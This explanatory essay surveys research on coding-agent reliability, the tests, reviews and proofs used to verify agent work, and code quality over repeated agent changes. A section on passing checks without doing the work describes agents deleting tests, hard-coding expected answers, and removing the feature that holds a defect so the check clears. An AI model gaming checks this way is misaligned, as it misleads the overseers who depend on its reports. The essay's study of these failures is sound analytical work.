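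The erratic agent is more useful when a program can check the answers, because at least one of its five attempts will almost always succeed. Without such a check, the consistent agent is better because the team can learn which tasks to leave to people.

In VentureBeat's test, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts. Three of these passes were on the simplest bug and none were on the hardest. The other seven were spread over three bugs with three attempts each, so the model must have fixed at least one of those bugs on some attempts and failed on others. The test is small, but it shows that one of the strongest current models can still give different results on the same repair.

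Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divided reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in the task, predictability of failures, and safety (how severe the errors are). They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This is compatible with fast-growing time horizons, because a model can raise its average by learning new tasks while remaining erratic on others.

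The same gap appears on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants. A model that is right 97% of the time would have the same 86% chance of getting five independent attempts all right. Error rates on ordinary questions should be lower, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. Most of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which matters less in software than in many other jobs.

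### What another nine costs

Engineers often describe reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. If so, an agent that impresses people by succeeding 90% of the time could still need much more work to become dependable.

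The table uses measured trends to give a rough estimate of how long it would be before agents reach each level of reliability on tasks that take a person eight hours. It starts from a 27-hour horizon and assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Reliability on eight-hour tasks | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 16 months | 30 months |
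| 99.9% | 28 months | 50 months |

Each additional nine of reliability takes about 12 months with a constant hazard and about 20 with a falling one. Karpathy's claim therefore holds in calendar time under either formula, if horizons keep doubling at a steady pace and k stays the same. Ord reports that k has changed little as models have improved.

Even if each nine takes the same time to add, it may cost more than the one before, because companies have spent more and more on computing and research while horizons grew. The share of progress that this spending explains is disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with the research.

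Progress at 80% reliability has been uneven. METR's 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. The 80% horizon then reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam. Some of this is noise, but comparing only the two 2025 models would have wrongly suggested that reliability had stalled.

Agents have improved quickly on real work at moderate success rates. At OpenAI, their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35% in October, higher than their 23% on tasks of two to four hours in March. So the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

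Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure, which already includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, is one thirty-third of the length Naam gets by extrapolating METR's trend. It also grew much more slowly between June and October than that trend would predict. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might finish up to 10 times faster, but that can't account for a factor of 33.

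Some failures may have little to do with how long a task is. Suppose 5% of requests fail however short they are, because the agent misunderstands what the person wants or lacks access to a file. Its success rate can't exceed 95%, even if its time horizon grows to a year. The table leaves out these failures, so its dates are probably too early for real work. To reach 99%, the team would have to fix the causes one by one, by giving clearer requests and better access.

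A team can also raise reliability without a better model, for example from 99% to 99.9%, by adding a check that catches nine out of 10 mistakes. The team still has to redo the work that the check rejects, and the check has to catch the mistakes that the agent overlooked.

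## What tests, reviews and proofs can catch

A verifier is a program or procedure that decides whether a piece of work passes. Teams that use coding agents rely mainly on five kinds, and one kind can miss a mistake that another catches easily.

| Verifier | How it works | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Inputs and requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
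| Static rule checker | Searches the code for forbidden patterns without running it | Rules that nobody has encoded, and most errors in what the program computes |
| Model reviewer | A second language model reads the change and comments on it | Rules the model doesn't know and problems it overlooks |
| Human reviewer | A person reads the change and accepts it or asks for corrections | Parts the person skims, and behavior that is hard to see from the code |
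| Formal proof | A program checks every step of a proof that a precise statement is true | Whether the statement expresses what people wanted |

### Code that passes every test

Suppose the agent in the training comparison has to write a function that lists the result of every run, including the ones that crashed. A crashed run has no score, so its score is the special value None. The agent writes this:

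```python
def report(runs):
    return [f"{r['name']}: {r['score']}" for r in runs if r["score"]]
```

The condition at the end of the function keeps only runs that have a score. A test gives the function two runs, "old" with a score of 81 and "new" with a score of 79, and expects the lines "old: 81" and "new: 79". The function returns those lines, so the test passes. But if a run crashes and has no score, the function leaves it out without warning, which breaks the team's requirement that the agent report every run. It also drops any run that scores zero, because Python treats zero as false in a condition.

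Many teams also measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage is 100% here, because the test runs the whole function. A test that included a crashed run would expose the bug, but someone has to think of including one. If the agent writes both the function and its tests, it can make the same oversight in both.

### What maintainers reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this kind of gap matters in real projects. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source software. The benchmark automatically runs the project's tests to decide whether an agent has solved a problem. Four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person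 or an agent had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards, which tests aren't meant to catch. In other cases, the tests had missed that the change broke another part of the program or didn't solve the reported problem. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The opposite error, where the tests reject a change that a maintainer would have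 accepted, occurred on only one of 27 problems.

Human review is also inconsistent. The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have risen since then, but most of the disagreements were about details. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human-written changes to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable version.

The agents in this study had one attempt, whereas in ordinary work an agent could respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with the agents' work. But the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better. The tasks were also small, and human solutions averaged about 17 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better. The agents' test scores rose faster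 than their acceptance rates over the period, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model at each point.

### Passing a check without doing the work

An agent usually keeps working until its tests pass, but it can make them pass without writing correct code. It can delete a failing test, change the expected answer, or write code that returns the right answer only for the test's inputs. The function above could ignore its input and always return "old: 81" and "new: 79". Read-only test files stop an agent from altering the tests, but it can still write the answers into the code. Doing so is much harder if the agent never sees the tests.

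*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) cites earlier studies in which coding agents altered tests and hard-coded answers. Wynter's own experiment measures a similar shortcut, in which newer models get rid of a defect by deleting the feature that contains it.

Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 changes that each added a small feature to an open-source project. A few defects were visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in certain code or a requirement that every new command have a test. Claude Code attempted each change five times with each of three models.

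In one condition, the agent worked alone, with instructions to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules. Each finding located a violation and described the goal of the repair, but didn't supply the fix. CodeAssure also warned the agent if it deleted a file that the change had added. Wynter repeated the experiment with this deletion check turned off. A run counted as a repair only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature remained.

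| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, agent alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| Repaired, with findings | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| Feature removed, agent alone | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check | 15% | 23% | 14% |
| Feature removed, with findings and deletion check | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Fable, the largest model, removed the new feature most often. Working alone, it eliminated the defects in 80% of its runs, but in many of those runs it also removed the feature. A benchmark that checked only whether the defects were gone would have ranked Fable above Sonnet, 80% to 72%, although the two fixed the defects and kept the feature in about the same share of runs.

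The findings alone did little to prevent removal, except with Fable. They identify the faulty code, and deleting that code is the quickest way to clear the finding. The deletion check helped because it added a requirement to keep the feature, but it detected only missing or emptied files. In two of the Python changes, agents sometimes kept the file but deleted the function that broke the rule, along with the behavior the change was supposed to add. The table doesn't count these runs as repairs.

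Agents working alone repaired 14 or 15 of the 15 runs with visible defects, depending on the model, but only 5 to 19 of the 45 runs in which the defect broke a rule about the project's structure or process. So the hard part was discovering the rule. When given findings, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did alone, and it cost $0.17 per change compared with Fable's $0.91.

The benefit of the findings may be smaller in an ordinary project. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the checker's rules covered the kinds of defect that Wynter had planted. Few real projects have such a complete set of rules. The agents given findings also had different instructions and could take a second session if any findings remained. None of the agents could compile code or run tests, which would have easily caught some of their broken repairs.

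A checker can also make an agent less thorough. One change had broken four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call. Without CodeAssure's findings, it had repaired the defect in every run.

### Edits to code that was already sound

Wynter also gave the agents five changes that contained no defect. Working alone, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20. Fable deleted the feature in its other five runs, so it never accepted a change as it was. The agents had been told to fix any problems, which may have led them to expect some.

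In all 75 runs with CodeAssure, the checker reported nothing to fix and the agents left the code alone. The agents had been told only to fix the checker's findings, so this doesn't show that a checker stops agents from making unnecessary edits. It does suggest that a team should ask for a review and a repair separately, so that a person or a program can confirm a problem before the agent edits anything.

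### Turning written rules into checks

A static rule checker breaks a program into parts, such as functions, calls and imports, and searches them for patterns. Within seconds, it can find every place where the code that draws a web page reads directly from the database, but only if someone has encoded a rule against it. Wynter ran nine free tools in their standard configuration on the 31 planted defects, and together they found 8. Builds of the Rust projects found six of these, because the compiler or the project's build settings already enforced the relevant rules.

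Most teams write their rules in ordinary language, in an instruction file. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that converts those rules into checks:

1. The tool splits the file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself.
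3. The model sorts the rules by what they govern, which can be the commands an agent runs, patterns in the code, the structure of the project, or design principles that require judgment.
4. A coding agent writes a short Python program to check each rule. For design principles, it writes guidelines for a model that acts as a judge.
5. The checks run while an agent works on the project, and the agent sees any violation in time to correct it.

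The instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids the command "npm run compile". If an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks the command and shows the agent the rule. The judge for design principles can only issue warnings, because its verdicts are less certain.

To measure accuracy, Sharma generated 788 checks for 12 projects and ran them on the existing code. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations. People examined a random sample of 384 and found that 82.8% were genuine, so about one alarm in six was false. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. Some false alarms come from a deliberate choice to read ambiguous rules strictly. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages) blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder.

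Sharma then had GPT-5.2 attempt 300 programming tasks in these projects. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the finished changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file. This comparison favors ContextCov, because the same checks that scored the changes had also given the agent feedback. The projects' own tests are a more independent measure. By that measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without it, so following the rules didn't make its code less likely to work.

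In the same data, test results were a poor guide to whether a change followed the rules. Without ContextCov, 55% of the changes that followed every rule passed the tests, and so did 49% of the changes that broke at least one. Of the 159 changes that passed, 49 broke a rule. The agent passed the tests and followed every rule on 52% of the tasks with ContextCov and 37% without it.

The projects had no instruction files, so Sharma had a model write them from the existing documentation and settings. Files that people write may be vaguer and harder to convert into checks. They also go out of date, and a check then enforces the outdated rule. An agent that only reads the outdated file can at least notice that the code conflicts with it.

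### A second model as reviewer

A model reviewer can look for problems that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as a report that leaves out an inconvenient result. It needs no project-specific setup and can read far more changes than a person can. But it may not know the project's rules, and the agent may act on its comments even when they are wrong.

Wynter tested GitHub Copilot's code review, in its default configuration, on the planted defects. Copilot commented on each change, and the agent then had one session to respond. With this help, Haiku repaired the defect in 32% of its runs and Sonnet in 46%, but neither result was a significant improvement on working alone. On the sound changes, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Copilot had no custom instructions about the projects' rules, and a reviewer with such instructions might do better.

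Sharma had Claude Opus 4.5 check each change against the instruction file and give the agent feedback for up to five rounds. The agent solved 52.3% of the tasks, about the same as with no reviewer. It used all five rounds on 28% of the tasks, compared with 10% for ContextCov, often because it repeatedly failed to fix the same issue.

According to the paper, model review also lowered compliance with the rules from 67.0% to 50.3%, but that result is doubtful. The paper reports that 151 of the 300 reviewed changes had no violations and that the average was 1.01 violations per change. It gives the same two numbers for the reviewer's own verdict on those changes. Two different measures are unlikely to match so closely, so the paper may have used one set of figures for both. Only 29% of the changes made without feedback met the reviewer's own standard, so the feedback helped by that measure.

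Runs of the same model tend to make the same choices, so a reviewer that uses the agent's model is likely to accept the agent's mistakes. A team can use a different model for the review, and can also have the reviewer check specific requirements, such as whether the report lists every run in the log.

### A proof of the local smoothing conjecture

Formal proof is much stricter than the other verifiers. Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and their proofs, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms or from results already proved. If one step has a gap, the proof fails, however convincing it looks to a reader.

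In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are far less focused than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's model produced the proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

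Searches of this kind often fail. Earlier that month, OpenAI published several hundred other mathematical results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems the model attempted at about 4,000, with full or partial solutions reported for 372 of them, or about 9%. This failure rate hardly matters for a proof that passes Lean. A less reliable model needs more attempts and costs more to run, but Lean still rejects its faulty proofs.

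Ordinary tests let some wrong answers through. If only one attempt in 100 is right, and the tests pass every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, about five wrong answers will pass for every right one, so a passing answer will be wrong about five times in six. The more often the agent fails, the stricter the verifier has to be for a passing answer to be equally reliable.

Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the solutions in OpenAI's earlier release came with a complete Lean proof. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Three withdrawals are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect this pattern if Lean catches errors that other checks miss.

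### What a proof leaves open

A Lean proof shows only that its formal statement is true. For a sorting function, an obvious statement to prove is that the output is always in ascending order. But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the function is fast enough to use.

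Mathematicians face the same difficulty. Four days after OpenAI's earlier release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. The Lean check therefore doesn't verify the written argument, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

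In mathematics, people can often rule out a mismatch between the problem and the formal statement because the statement is short. One of OpenAI's results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page proof, but Leech and colleagues point out that its statement in Lean takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. An expert can read those lines carefully and leave Lean to check the proof.

Software requirements can rarely be stated so briefly. Dente and colleagues needed a 500-line specification for the interface of one simple blogging server, and a real product has many more requirements, most of which nobody has written down. Some, such as a page being easy to use, can't be stated precisely. Others depend on things outside the code, such as how another company's server responds. A team can still prove or enforce narrow properties, such as the few project rules that the Rust builds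 enforced.

In research, the main claim is usually about what happens in the world. The team needs an experiment, not a proof, to show that the new training method will score higher on real data. It could prove that its script gives both methods the same number of epochs, but not that this makes the comparison fair.

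## What happens to a code base after many agent changes

Tests and reviews usually cover one change at a time. A merged change becomes part of the code that the next agent reads and edits, so it can pass every check and still make later work harder.

### How an early choice affects later changes

In the training comparison, the agent can add the new method in at least two ways. It can copy the existing training script into a second file and change the lines that differ, or it can move the shared parts, such as loading data and saving scores, into functions that both methods call. Both versions can pass the same tests, and copying is quicker and less likely to break the old method.

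Suppose the team later has 10 methods and wants every run to record its batch size. An agent can make this edit once if the methods share functions, but must repeat it in 10 files if each method has its own copy. If it has a 2% chance of getting each file wrong, it has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake. The faulty script may still run, and the team may then compare two methods whose scripts differ in more than the method.

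Sharing code isn't always better, because if the team drops the new method after a week, the agent did the extra work for nothing. The right choice depends on what the team will ask for next, which they rarely mention in the request. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work a shortcut causes later.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with their own early choices. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. In the first stage, the agent writes a program from scratch. In each later stage, it gets a new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organize the code.

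One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds its search around Python in the first stage has to rewrite much of it in the second and fifth stages.

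The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem without failing a test. This standard is strict because the program must pass every test for the current stage and all earlier ones. If a model makes one mistake in the second stage and never repairs it, the program fails every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages and the tests of explicitly specified features in 66.8%. Many of its failures therefore involved error handling, unstated edge cases or features from earlier stages.

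Current models may do much better. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, runs the leaderboard for *SlopCode Bench*. GPT-5.5 was still first on it in June 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code, whether or not it worked. They noticed that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated, and they call this structural erosion. To measure it, they use cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds roughly one more. They then give each function a mass:

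mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so each has a mass of 25. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8. If the agent split the large function into four functions with a complexity of about 6 each, erosion would fall to zero, although the program would have just as many decision points. Erosion therefore measures how concentrated the complexity is, and a program with low erosion can still be hard to follow.

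Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of the runs.

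The researchers calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits (recorded sets of edits) from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per stage or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The table compares code written under different conditions. The agents wrote small new programs, and their prompt asked only for a correct solution. Many of the human projects are mature libraries with several maintainers, and one sampled commit may involve far less new work than one stage. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems, so the table can't show how much human-written code would have eroded under the agents' conditions.

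A prompt that told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and similar faults made the code cleaner at the start, and GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But quality still tended to decline from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the prompt. Of the three models tested, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved over the course of a problem. GPT-5.5 also fully passed fewer stages with the prompt (9.2%) than without it (14.8%).

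It is unclear how much erosion matters to the next agent. A program's erosion had practically no correlation with the pass rate in the next stage (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with that stage's cost. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. This doesn't prove that long programs cause failures, because programs are longest in the last stages, which may be harder anyway.

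### The same task from two starting points

To separate the effect of a task's difficulty from that of the code's state, researchers have to give an agent the same task on two versions of a code base. Pan, Zhang and colleagues did this in October 2026 in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems, each run once with GPT-5.6 Luna and once with DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

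Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both versions started from identical code, the gap was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

The gap is 14.0 points if a success also requires all the tests from earlier changes to pass. The table uses this stricter definition.

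| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole loss came from cases where the agent's earlier work failed its tests. This is partly true by definition, since the agent then has to fix those failures to succeed. But even counting only the new task, agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in those cases. When the earlier work passed its tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code.

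One failure involved python_unidiff, a library that reads files describing edits. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a description as text. Its version split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, so the tests failed. In the next task, the agent found this faulty logic, reused it in a second function and failed again. The same agent solved this task when it started from the developers' version.

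In another project, the scheduling library parse_crontab, the agent's first change passed its tests but led to failures in a later task. The first task was to make the library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function xrange. The developer defined xrange at the top of the file as another name for its replacement, so all the code in the file could use it. The agent fixed only the places that the task exercised, and later code from the project's history used xrange elsewhere in the file. When the agent then had to let users write "sun" at the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests crashed in code unrelated to weekdays because xrange was undefined.

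The parse_crontab case shows how a narrow fix can pass every current test but omit something that later code needs. The danger is somewhat smaller than this case suggests, because the people who wrote the later code were working with a file that defined xrange. If they had been working with the agent's version, they would probably have noticed that the name was missing.

Cases where the agent's earlier code got in the way were also uncommon. Pan and colleagues looked at 619 pairs in which the agent's code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the new task. In 36 of them, the agent succeeded only when it started from the developers' code, and in 53 it succeeded only when it started from its own. The size and complexity of the agent's earlier changes didn't predict when its code would get in the way, which fits the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench.

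The experiment carried every change forward, including those that failed, and the agents couldn't see the tests. An ordinary team would run its old tests and reject many of these changes. The sequences were also short, and the developers' typical change was only 17 lines long. Technical debt from a poor design may take many more than three small changes to appear, especially since people had already designed these projects.

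### A company that doubled its output

Studies of working programmers cover longer periods and larger code bases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI coding tools without a spending limit.

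The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting up their work. Developers chose when to start using AI, so its effect is hard to isolate. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

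The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One would expect more reverts if agents had been filling the code base with faulty changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. A team may instead patch the faulty code, live with it or never find the problem. The number of reverts can also rise while their share stays stable. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, so the company still had more faulty changes to undo.

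AI use raised the number of pull requests by an estimated 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But the result is still a reason for caution about applying benchmark results from small, new programs to a company's oldest systems.

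### Who reads the changes

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. He et al. found that the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

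The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and about half of all pull requests got only an approval without a comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same author's other changes of similar size.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, a rate that has held steady since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight points lower, though this gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. The rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024,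 before such agents existed, so agents explain only part of the difference from the 80% rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without an explicit review.

Less human review doesn't necessarily make code worse, since human reviewers miss many faults and automated reviews catch some. But people also learn how a code base works by reviewing it. If nobody has read a part of the system, the team has to rely on agents to explain it when something breaks, and is less able to notice when agents start copying a bad design.

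### More code, but fewer extra releases

A growing code base is worth the extra maintenance if the product also improves. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when the tools were less common.

With three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), the cumulative effects were:

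| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects a developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

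output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 without adding human effort raises output by only 24%, and no amount of code raises it by more than 26%. To raise output further, the team needs more human effort or tools that take over some of the human stages, as automated reviews have begun to do.

The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, and a release can contain more improvements than it used to. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to release.

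If code grows much faster than the product, later agents have more to read and search for each improvement. In SlopCodeBench, program length was the best predictor of the next stage's cost. Nobody has yet shown that the same happens in large company code bases.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. People still cite the result, but the tools tested are now almost two years old.

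A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

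Both trials measured the time to finish a task, so even a large speedup would not show how the change affects later work. Some developers in the follow-up reported that code quality and the amount of testing and documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI.

### Amazon's outages

Conflicting accounts of outages at Amazon show how hard it can be to trace a failure to an agent. In February 2026, according to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, AWS. Amazon replied that there had been only one, in December 2025, which affected a single cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, says that in the December event Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, tore down and replaced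 a live system. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The second dispute concerned Amazon's online store. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that the website and app had gone down for nearly six hours after a faulty software deployment. A briefing note for the meeting, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a trend of incidents, listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of AI were not yet fully established. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

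Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one.

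The two accounts may partly describe different events. The deleted passage covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered outages within about a week. Amazon has an interest in defending its tools, but it also has the incident records, and nobody outside the company has published evidence that AI-written code caused the six-hour outage. Amazon says the causes included excessive permissions and outdated documentation. Both problems existed before AI, but agents can act on excessive permissions and outdated documentation faster than people can.

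### Why benchmarks and field data differ

Agents fail most stages in SlopCodeBench, while the average developer in He and colleagues' study opened twice as many pull requests and the company's revert share did not rise. These results are compatible because they measure different outcomes. A program fails a stage if it mishandles one hidden edge case. In a company, the same fault might not affect a customer for months, and it would count toward the revert share only if someone undid the change.

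Companies also have safeguards that the benchmarks remove. Developers can run existing tests, correct the agent and abandon bad attempts before they open a pull request. They choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may keep the riskiest work for themselves. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a faulty first change always stayed in the code, and that caused most of the harm.

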